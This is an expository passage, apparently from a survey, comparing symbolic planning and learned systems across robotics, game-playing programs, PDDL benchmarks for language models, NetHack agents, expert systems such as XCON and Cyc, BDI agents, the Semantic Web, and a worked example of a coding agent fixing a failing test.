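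But better planning alone would not have been enough for π0 to succeed, since the planner-guided version already had optimal plans and completed no games. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the arm's movements. It often retried a missed grasp but kept failing to reach the right position. They suggest that the version without a planner did better because it had partly memorised the three-block game.

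### How errors compound

If every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

P = p^n

At 95% per step, a robot completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time, since 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

The same formula accounts for most of the three-block result. The hybrid succeeded on 99% of single moves, which implies a 93% success rate (0.99^7) for a whole seven-move game. The VLA succeeded on 87%, which implies 38%. The measured rates were 95% and 34%, so the hybrid's lead came mostly from its trained policies' more accurate movements rather than from a better plan.

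With four blocks, the formula predicts 86% for the hybrid and 12% for the VLA. The VLA actually scored zero because it repeated the movements of the three-block game and took the first block to the wrong platform. The planner-guided version made the same mistake, even though it was given the correct platform in its command. The planner did matter in the four-block game, because it could find a 15-move solution that was not in any of the demonstrations.

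A robot can fail much less often if it notices its mistakes and tries again, for example by reaching for a marble it dropped. If it can repeat each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, the chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. A task of twenty such steps then succeeds about 95% of the time. Retrying helps less when the failure can't be undone, as when the robot breaks a glass, or when the same error is likely to recur. A camera that misjudges a distance, for instance, may misjudge it again.

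TiPToP currently cannot retry. It succeeded in 118 of the 173 diagnostic trials, or 68%. If retries had fixed all 31 bad grasps, the rate would have been 86%, though some would surely have failed again. Shen and colleagues propose taking a new picture and replanning after each object, which would give TiPToP the kind of check Shakey had.

On long tasks, a robot must also keep track of which step it has reached. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a symbolic list of steps to a VLA. The program splits an instruction into actions such as "pick", "place" and "close", and gives the VLA the current one. It moves to the next step only when a trained classifier and a written rule both allow it. For a pick, the rule requires that the gripper has received the command to close and that something is holding its fingers apart.

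With only five demonstrations per task, the list raised success on long simulated tasks from 29.3% to 42%, although the lower figure has a standard error of nearly 15 points. On a real arm, success rose from 40% to 60%. Planner guidance did better here than in Duggan and colleagues' work, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues trained the VLA on both whole instructions and single steps.

The list did little to make the VLA less sensitive to its surroundings. When the researchers changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting or wording, average success fell by about 25 points both without the list (from 71.2% to 45.4%) and with it (from 76.5% to 51.8%).

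A planner can also rule out impossible actions, such as taking an apple from a closed fridge. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to explore a simulated home and record where things are. A language model then writes a plan, while a program blocks any word that could not lead to a possible action and a search compares the remaining plans. In ALFWorld, one of the two simulators, the system solved more than 95% of the tasks, but less than a third with either the blocking or the search alone. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the vision-language model had missed or misidentified something while exploring. The simulator handled all the movements, so the test did not measure how reliably a robot would grasp objects.

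### Unfamiliar homes and factories

The comparisons so far involved a fixed arm or a simulator, and mostly rigid objects. A planner like TiPToP's wraps each object in a hull, but a towel has no fixed shape to wrap. Every home also has different furniture. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the biggest challenge in robotics is performing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects.

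Figure tested its Helix 2.5 network on this problem in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure's humanoid had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed in homes where none of its training data had been collected. The earlier Helix 02 could unload a dishwasher, but according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), it depended on data from the places where it would work.

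To pass the toy task, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. A folded towel passed only if its four corners were within about an inch of meeting. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and a run failed if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used the same fixed version of the network in all 30 homes, and kept the test objects out of the task training data.

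Helix 2.5 completed 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the newspaper Kommersant. The network had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things, which contributors record with phones and wearable cameras. An otherwise identical network without this initial training completed 9%.

Because nothing else differed, this is good evidence that videos of people can help a robot cope with new homes. Figure also reports that training on Index made the robot better at correcting its own mistakes. For example, it would walk round a bed to fix a badly placed fold, which an open-loop system could not do.

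The company also trained four networks on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting recorded actions by a predictable amount. That error helps in planning a larger training run, but it does not show how quickly the share of finished beds will rise.

A capable robot can still fail often because the chance of failure compounds with each object it handles. If a robot tidied all of 14 toys in 56% of its attempts, it would be succeeding with about 96% of individual toys. To clear the room 99 times out of 100, it could fail with only about one toy in 1,400. Figure itself says that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

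High success rates are easier to reach in factories because the work is more repetitive. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, working behind extra safety barriers. When Google DeepMind (2026) introduced its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July, it said that most robots still do narrow, repetitive work and follow pre-programmed routines or a remote operator's commands.

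Helix 2.5's 56% can't be ranked against TiPToP's 59% because the tasks and scoring differed. In the home trials, a learned system handled cloth and moved around real homes, which the planners in the direct comparisons did not attempt.

### Learned skills inside a planner

A planner is easier to extend when engineers can describe a new action exactly. Shen and colleagues added whiteboard wiping to TiPToP in less than a day. They wrote a description of the action and a controller for the strokes, and added two symbols, one for an eraser and one for a clean surface. The planner could then combine wiping with picking and placing, so the arm could erase a board and put everything in a bowl without a demonstration of the full sequence.

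Folding cloth or opening a stiff drawer is much harder to program by hand. For such jobs, Shen and colleagues suggest that TiPToP could call a learned policy, which would react to each slip while the planner tracked the order of steps. Chavan, Shi and colleagues are building a system of this kind around π0.5 (*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, 2026). It represents the steps as a graph and uses cameras to check whether each one has happened, including steps that a person carries out. They have tested whether the policy can choose the right object and container, but not yet the whole system.

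A planner can use a learned skill only if it has a description of when the skill works and what it changes. For a drawer-opening policy, the precondition might be that the gripper can reach the handle, and the effect that the drawer is open. But the policy may fail if the drawer sticks, or it may knock over a cup in front of the drawer, so engineers would have to add those possibilities to the description or find a way to learn them from data.

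## What became of the search tree in games and planning?

A chess program has exact information about where every piece stands and what each move will do, so it avoids most of the difficulties that a robot's planner faces. Trained networks have replaced the hand-written rules for judging chess positions, but the strongest programs still search a tree of moves. In general planning, the best language models now solve about as many standard test problems as the best classical planners, but they use much more computation. The dungeon game NetHack has been harder for learned systems. Hand-written bots beat learned ones in 2021, and today's agents are still far from winning the game.

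### Minimax and Deep Blue

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses half the moves, so a program can't just look for a path to a winning position. The minimax method assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. An evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is, scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

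| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +6 | −2 |

White should play A. The best position in the tree is under B, but Black would never allow it.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has calculated that A is worth +1, it looks at the first reply to B and finds −2. That reply alone makes B worse than A, so the program can skip the second reply. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side produces 35^8, or about 2.3 trillion, final positions. A program that always examined the best move first would need to evaluate only about three million of them. Real programs have to estimate the best order, so they save less.

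IBM's Deep Blue ran this kind of search on custom chips that examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. Its evaluation function used about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file, and IBM's team set most of their weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters. Deep search made up for some of the function's omissions. For example, if the function gave no penalty for a knight that was about to be trapped, searching a few moves further would often reveal the loss. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997.

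### Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaZero

The same approach worked badly in Go, where a position offers about 250 moves and nobody could write a good evaluation function. In 2006, Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Follow the tree down from the current position, choosing moves that have done well so far or that the program has rarely tried.
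2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Estimate the value of that position. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording the winner.
4. Update the average result of every move along the path.

The tree therefore grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network instead of random games. For any position, the network estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and gives each legal move a probability. In the first step, AlphaZero follows the move with the highest value of

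Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c sets how much weight exploration gets. The table compares two moves after 36 tries, with c = 1.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average result, Q | 0.30 | 0.20 |
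| Network's probability, P | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tries, n | 29 | 7 |
| Exploration term | 0.6 × 6 / 30 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 6 / 8 = 0.30 |
| Total | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The search tries B next because it has tried B so few times, even though A has the better average and the higher probability. If neither average changed, it would go back to A after four more tries of B. When time runs out, AlphaZero normally plays the move it has tried most often.

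AlphaZero also used its search to train the network, starting from random weights and playing against itself. After each game, the training program shifted the network's move probabilities towards the share of tries the search had given each move, and its estimates of the outcome towards the actual result. A better network improved the next searches, which gave the network better targets.

In DeepMind's main chess match, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its neural network made up for a search a thousand times smaller. It arrived at many standard openings, including the Queen's Gambit, without seeing any human games, and it often gave up material to make its remaining pieces more active. Its designers supplied the rules of chess but none of the strategy that Deep Blue's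 team had written down.

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without using the game's rules. One part of its network turned the position into a list of numbers, a second predicted how a move would change that list, and a third estimated the result and the most promising moves. MuZero searched a tree of these lists, which didn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. It matched AlphaZero at chess and learned 57 Atari video games. During training, it still needed the real game to supply the legal moves and show who had won.

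### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search and, in 2020, added a neural evaluation called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A network as large as AlphaZero's would be far too slow for a program that evaluates tens of millions of positions a second. NNUE is small and avoids repeating work. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, and most moves change only a few of them. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on g1 from a running total and adds those for a knight on f3.

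Stockfish then examined fewer positions per second but played much better because it evaluated them more accurately. Its developers later trained its networks partly on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Stockfish therefore combined knowledge from self-play with the kind of search that Deep Blue had used.

That combination leads the current standings. On 19 April 2026, the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Stockfish 3652 and Leela 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). A 208-point lead implies that Stockfish should score about 77% in a match against Leela. The same month, Stockfish won its twelfth Top Chess Engine Championship season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Reckless, the runner-up, also combines alpha-beta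 search with a small network.

The forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) reports that the final ended 59–41. It also lists Leela's scores as the losing finalist in the previous six seasons, which range from 41.5 to 48 points out of 100, much closer than the ratings imply. The rating lists and the championship use different hardware, openings and time limits, and Leela's strength depends heavily on its graphics processor, so although Stockfish is clearly ahead, the size of its lead is uncertain.

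Chess networks are also strong without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied BT4, one of Leela's networks, which plays at grandmaster level when it picks the move with the highest probability. Playing this way, it won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Ruoss and colleagues trained their own network on Stockfish's evaluations, and they acknowledge that Leela's networks play better than theirs without search.

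### Language models against classical planners

General planning is a different test, because a planner has to accept a new set of actions with each problem. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes actions by their preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did. Language models did poorly at first, but by 2025 they had improved enough that *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with winners of the International Planning Competition.

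The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, running lifts and delivering packages. Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but could not run code. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan from the language models. The researchers also replaced every name with a random string to test whether the models relied on the meanings of words. This renaming makes no difference to a classical planner.

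| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's results varied widely by domain. It beat Scorpion Maidu by 44 to 23 on problems about making and serving sandwiches, but lost by 16 to 31 on problems about planetary rovers. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved at least 253 problems, more than Gemini did. The planners also used far less computing power, typically needing seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors.

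Scrambling the names hurt the weaker models most. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it may have remembered similar problems from its training. But memory can't explain the whole result, because in the four domains it never identified, Gemini solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether a model's plans are also short. They gave Gemini 3 Pro problems from Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. In the main test, it had to find certain blocks, each in a different stack, and build a tower from them. The fewest possible steps are

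2 × (number of blocks lying on top of the wanted ones) + 2 × (number of wanted blocks − 1)

If three wanted blocks have two, none and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 steps. LAMA started to fail or to produce needlessly long plans at about 25 wanted blocks. Gemini found the shortest plan for some problems with more than 100. It also solved large problems that described the stacks as an abstract graph, without mentioning blocks or tables, though it began to fail at smaller sizes.

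These results are weaker evidence about search than they seem. The formula exists because clearing the wanted blocks and then stacking them solves every problem of this kind. A programmer could write that recipe in a few lines, whereas LAMA has to use a method meant for planning problems in general. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each stack, so that the recipe no longer gave the shortest plan, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems. But it found the shortest plan for only 10%, down from 21% in the main test, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. A* search, which guarantees a shortest plan, solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each.

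Smaller and older models still depend heavily on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on 40 small Blocksworld problems, replacing more and more of the names with meaningless ones. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40%, although the problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same. In *EvoPlan* (2026), language models solved none of the renamed problems when they wrote the plans directly, while a hybrid of the open model Qwen3-32B and symbolic planning solved 74% of one renamed set and 79% of another.

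Classical planners can also fail because of how a goal is worded. *EvoPlan* tested Fast Downward, a widely used planner, on household tasks. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose goals used terms from its description of the actions, but none of the 75 that asked for something to be heated, cleaned or cooled, because the description had no matching terms. The hybrid solved 98.5% of the full set. A person would easily connect "heat the potato" with using a microwave, but somebody has to make that connection for a planner.

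### Kambhampati's generate-and-check proposal

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, argued in 2024 that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own because they have no internal model of the world. He and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and separate programs check it against a formal description of the actions. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. In the earlier box-fetching example, the model might generate a plan that starts with pushing the box. The checker would report that the robot is not yet in the room with the box, and the model could add the missing step.

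Any plan that passes the check is correct according to the formal description, even if the model is unreliable. But the method does not guarantee that the model will ever suggest a good plan. As with a robot's retries, more attempts help only if the model does not keep making the same mistake.

Corrêa and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan. They also support the proposal, because Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems and only a checker can reliably identify which ones. Checking takes little compute, since a program only has to follow one given sequence of actions rather than search for it.

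Another kind of hybrid sends easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner, so it has to estimate difficulty first. Debnath and colleagues built a neural network to do this and compared it with an old planning heuristic, which estimates the length of a plan as if no action ever undid anything. Across three new domains, the average rank correlation with the true shortest plan length was 0.93 for the heuristic and 0.40 for the network, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

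### Hand-written bots in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player descends through more than 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and escapes with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and death is permanent. A winning game can take 100,000 steps or more.

Teams in the 2021 NetHack Challenge could enter trained agents or hand-written bots. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' report, says that hand-written bots took the first three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category. RAPH was a hybrid that used hand-written rules for nearly everything except fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between symbolic and neural bots at more than four times, perhaps because it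 leaves out hybrids.

AutoAscend kept a detailed record of the dungeon, the monsters and its own belongings, and chose among strategies that could interrupt one another. It stopped exploring when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting when it urgently needed to heal. In combat, it scored 34 possible actions, including attacks in eight directions, and took the highest-scoring one. It also followed simple hand-written rules for food. It ate safe, fresh corpses until it was full, ate its rations when it was hungry, and prayed if it was about to faint, unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns.

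These rules show why people had an advantage. Anyone who has read a guide to NetHack knows that prayer can cure hunger and that praying too often is dangerous. An agent learning by trial and error has to discover both facts from rewards that may arrive thousands of steps later, and its designers had no good way to give it the guide. Programmers could also write a plan such as "find Minetown" directly into a bot, whereas training seldom produced such long-term strategies.

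The competition ranked agents mainly by the game's score, which is a flawed measure of progress. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can keep raising its score by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. Hambro and colleagues saw some entrants deliberately keep their characters near the top of the dungeon. AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was only just above what players consider a beginner's, and no entrant came close to winning the game.

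Larger networks alone did not close the gap. Piterbarg and colleagues recorded AutoAscend's games and trained networks to imitate them. Their best agent played much better than earlier neural agents but still did worse than AutoAscend. At Meta, Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 40 billion steps with five hand-written rewards, including ones for exploring and eating. These agents reached several early landmarks more consistently than previous agents, but the researchers still call the game unsolved.

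Researchers now usually measure progress by how far the player gets. BALROG, a benchmark for language models, scores play in the *NetHack Learning Environment* from 0% at the starting point to 100% for a win. It bases the values in between on how often people who got that far went on to win. In its early results, the best model averaged 1.57% on this scale.

Hand-written knowledge still helps. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills in code, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, and let 14 language models choose among them. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost per game fell by 86% because the models had far fewer decisions to make. With the skills, GPT-5 reached the fourth level in 84% of its games, compared with 3% when it had to choose every keystroke.

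The library could not cover every situation. In one game, a guard demanded that GPT-5 drop its gold, and none of the skills could do that. GPT-5 dropped it using individual keystrokes, which that version of the agent could use alongside the skills. Cupiał and colleagues say that even with the skills, their agents are not close to solving NetHack.

The best recent results come from agents that can write and run code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a complete log of what it had seen and done, and the agent could write programs to search it. With GPT-5.6, the agent's best first game reached 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best game on BALROG's leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, but its average first game was much weaker. When the agent played the same dungeon five times and kept its log, its best game averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log, and one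 run reached 40.8%. Those repeated games were easier than normal play because the agent could look up places it had already visited. We can't tell from these figures whether the new agents would beat AutoAscend, because the 2021 competition used a different measure.

### Search programs written by language models

Some language models now build the symbolic description and the search themselves. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser ARC Prize, describes how the model wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in a shorthand it had invented.

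In one of the games, the player moves two blocks through a maze at the same time. Fox and colleagues' agent, running on GPT-5.5, worked out how each action moved the blocks and wrote those rules as code. Without being told to use a search tree, it then wrote a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences of moves before longer ones. The program found routes of more than 50 moves. The agent got full marks in all five attempts, while the same agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

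## How did software agents move from written rules to language models?

The agent that wrote its own maze search in ARC-AGI-3 worked out the game's rules by playing. Earlier software agents needed people to supply such rules. Programmers interviewed experts, wrote plans for every event they expected, and tried to label the web in a vocabulary that programs could reason about. These methods worked best where one organisation controlled the vocabulary and kept the rules up to date, as in a computer factory or an air-traffic system. A language-model agent gets most of its general knowledge from training on text, and uses compilers, databases and test suites for work that must be exact.

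### How an expert system chains rules

An expert system applies if-then rules, which its builders collect from human experts, to one narrow kind of problem. It has a knowledge base, which contains the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Suppose that a factory checks computer orders with three rules:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
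2. If a controller has no slot and the cabinet is full, add a second cabinet and put the controller in it.
3. If there are two cabinets with no cable between them, add a cable.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 then matches, and the engine adds a cabinet. That makes rule 3 match, and the engine adds a cable. No more rules match, so the program stops. This process, called forward chaining, leads from the disk drive to the cable even though no single rule connects them. Some expert systems chain backwards from a question, much as STRIPS worked backwards from a goal.

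The best-known forward-chaining system was XCON, originally called R1, which checked and completed orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital offered so many options that most orders were unique, and its own attempts to automate the job with ordinary software had failed. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how McDermott built the program at Carnegie Mellon University. A typical order had about 90 components and took about 1,000 steps to configure, with an average of three possible paths at each step. That makes 3^1000, or about 10^477, possible sequences, but XCON did little searching because its rules were specific enough to identify a correct next step. When two rules matched and one included all the other's conditions plus more, the engine chose the more specific rule. A rule for drives with built-in controllers would therefore override rule 1.

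### What it cost to maintain XCON

The first version took three months of work, had 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because the special cases needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list these cases in advance, but they recognised them when the program made a mistake. For two parts of the job, they wrongly insisted that they had already explained everything.

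In a test on 50 orders, XCON made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital started using it in January 1980. From May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. About two-fifths of those reports, covering about 16% of all orders, involved wrong or missing rules. The others came from errors in the parts database or the input, or from confusion among the staff.

Some complaints were about features nobody had thought to request. McDermott had designed XCON to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but the factory first asked the customer whether to add them or ship the other parts as spares. Supporting this took about 50 more rules. XCON also treated every customer's room as endlessly long, with all the cabinets in a straight line, so it couldn't calculate the exact length of some cables.

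Digital planned a group of 12 people to maintain XCON. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) reports that the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over, and that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital later trained such staff with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to about 12 every working day. By then, Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make changes easier.

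XCON was still a good investment. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*. A company with fewer orders would have found it much harder to justify a dozen specialists. Written rules remain a good choice where somebody already publishes them and accuracy matters. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of income tax calculations.

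### Cyc and common sense

XCON's rules covered computer parts and little else. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Lenat thought even children's encyclopedias were unlikely to contain such facts, because writers assume everyone knows them.

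Cyc's staff found facts to record by looking through random texts for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was wet. A reader knows that the head belongs to the horse, and that "its roof" would refer to the barn's roof. The staff would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, generalise the first fact to animals, and add that two horses never share a head and that a horse keeps the same head for life.

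Cyc could chain these facts together to infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling: a daughter is a child, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. Each rule is only usually true, so the chance of error grows with each step, as it does in a robot's task. Six independent rules that each held 95% of the time would all hold only about 74% of the time.

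Building Cyc took about 2,000 person-years. In an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or nearly $7 per assertion. Hiring more people didn't help, because larger teams generally got less done. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, but Liu concludes that it never did.

Speed was a second problem. Cyc used a very expressive logic to represent sentences such as "Ann hopes that Ben believes her". Its general theorem prover was so slow on this logic that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team switched it off. Cyc instead relied on over 1,100 special-purpose reasoning programs, including one that only balanced chemical equations.

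Cyc had some commercial uses. In one, it flagged possible insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that neighbours know each other. But MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that staff still interviewed the customer's experts for each new application.

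Chaudhri and colleagues think restricted access kept an open community from forming around Cyc, and they want to build a public resource of checked knowledge. Cyc's record therefore doesn't prove that hand-written common sense is useless. But Lenat's main reason for writing it by hand is much weaker now that language models have learned a great deal of common sense from text. They could probably do this because even when writers take a fact for granted, their sentences contain evidence for it.

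### Belief-desire-intention agents

An expert system like XCON could treat an order as fixed while it worked. An air-traffic system can't, because the planes keep moving. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents were a design for such conditions. The names come from a philosophical theory of human action, but in the program they refer to stored data. Beliefs describe the current situation, desires are the goals, and intentions are the plans that the agent has committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, give the loop, which in plain words runs as follows:

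1. Read the new events and find the plans that fit them.
2. Choose among those plans and add the chosen ones to the intentions.
3. Carry out the next action.
4. Collect any new events, then drop the goals that the agent has achieved or can no longer achieve.

People write the plans in advance. Each has an event that triggers it, preconditions, and a list of actions or smaller goals. Suppose a headwind delays a plane due to land at 19:01. The delay might trigger a plan to ask the pilot to speed up, with the precondition that the plane is below its maximum speed. If the plane is already at its maximum speed, the agent might instead use a plan to request a later landing slot.

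Rao and Georgeff's example, OASIS, was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind, up to 80 in all. The agent that set the landing order kept that order until every plane had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time, so it didn't recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed. Rao and Georgeff also avoided running a theorem prover inside the agents' decision loop, because nobody could predict how long a proof would take.

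Plans were easier to change than ordinary code. When plans replaced Fortran rules in an air-combat simulator, changing a pilot's tactics took less than a day instead of two months. But a BDI agent of this kind needs events in a form its designers anticipated. Radar reliably reports positions as numbers, but a shop's website might rename its "Buy" button "Order now", and a plan that looks for "Buy" would stop working.

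BDI systems also diagnosed faults on the space shuttle and managed telephone networks. The approach is now used mainly in research and in specialised software such as the agent platform Jason. The 2025 survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* covers attempts to use machine learning for some of what people used to write, such as the conditions under which a plan applies.

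### The Semantic Web plan

In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed making the web readable by software agents. Website owners would label their information using ontologies, formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. A clinic's page might state in code that Dr Lee is a physiotherapist, and an ontology would add that every physiotherapist is a healthcare provider.

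In the proposal's main example, Lucy asks her agent to arrange physiotherapy for her mother. According to Dalhousie University's *Software Agents*, the agent looks up the terms of the request in ontologies, collects the treatment details and agrees on a price with a service that finds providers. That service sends its own agents to check insurers' lists and clinics' sites. Lucy's agent then finds a suitable appointment and tentatively reserves it.

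For this to work, every clinic and insurer would have to describe itself in compatible terms, keep the descriptions accurate and answer requests from strangers' programs. Most had little reason to. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, blame competing technologies, changing priorities in industry and the complexity of the logical languages. These languages also treated missing facts differently than ordinary databases do. If a clinic doesn't appear in an insurer's database, a program normally concludes that the insurer doesn't cover it. The web ontology language OWL treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so Lucy's agent couldn't rule the clinic out.

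*The Semantic Web Might Work This Way Too!*, a parody on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, made fun of another weakness. In the original story, a ringing phone turns down every nearby device that has a volume control. In the parody, the phone also turns itself down, and its owner thinks nobody is on the line. The manufacturer's rule was valid but slightly too broad, much like an incomplete delete list in STRIPS.

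Parts of the plan succeeded where they benefited website owners or companies. Many sites now use schema.org, a simple shared vocabulary, to help search engines interpret their pages. Google and other large companies also use knowledge graphs, networks of facts about people, places and products. The independent agents that were supposed to negotiate with one another never became common.

### How a language-model agent fixes a failing test

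A language-model agent consists of a trained model and an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a request and a list of tools, such as "read a file" or "run a command". If the model's output contains a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. *From Tool Calling to Symbolic Thinking* (De la Torre, 2025) proposes a variant in which software pauses the model mid-sentence when the model writes code, runs the code and inserts the result.

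Suppose an online shop gives 10% off, and a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The test puts two £10 books in a basket and expects a total of £18.

1. The model asks to run the tests. The program runs them and returns "expected 18, got 19".
2. The model asks to search the code for "discount", then reads the file it finds. The code takes 10% off the first item only.
3. The model changes the code to discount every item, and asks for the tests again.
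4. The first test passes, but another now fails. It has a £10 book and a £10 gift card, and expects £19 because gift cards get no discount. The old code passed this test by luck.
5. The model writes a database query to see how the shop marks gift cards. The database returns the answer, and the model changes the code to leave them out.
6. Both tests pass, and the model writes a summary for the programmer.

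The table separates the learned parts of this job from the symbolic ones.

| Part of the job | Learned or symbolic? |
|---|---|
| Reading the request and choosing each action | Learned |
| Writing code and database queries | Learned, but the result is symbolic |
| Searching files | Symbolic |
| Compiling or running the code | Symbolic |
| Answering the database query | Symbolic |
| Comparing results with the tests | Symbolic |
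| Writing the summary | Learned |

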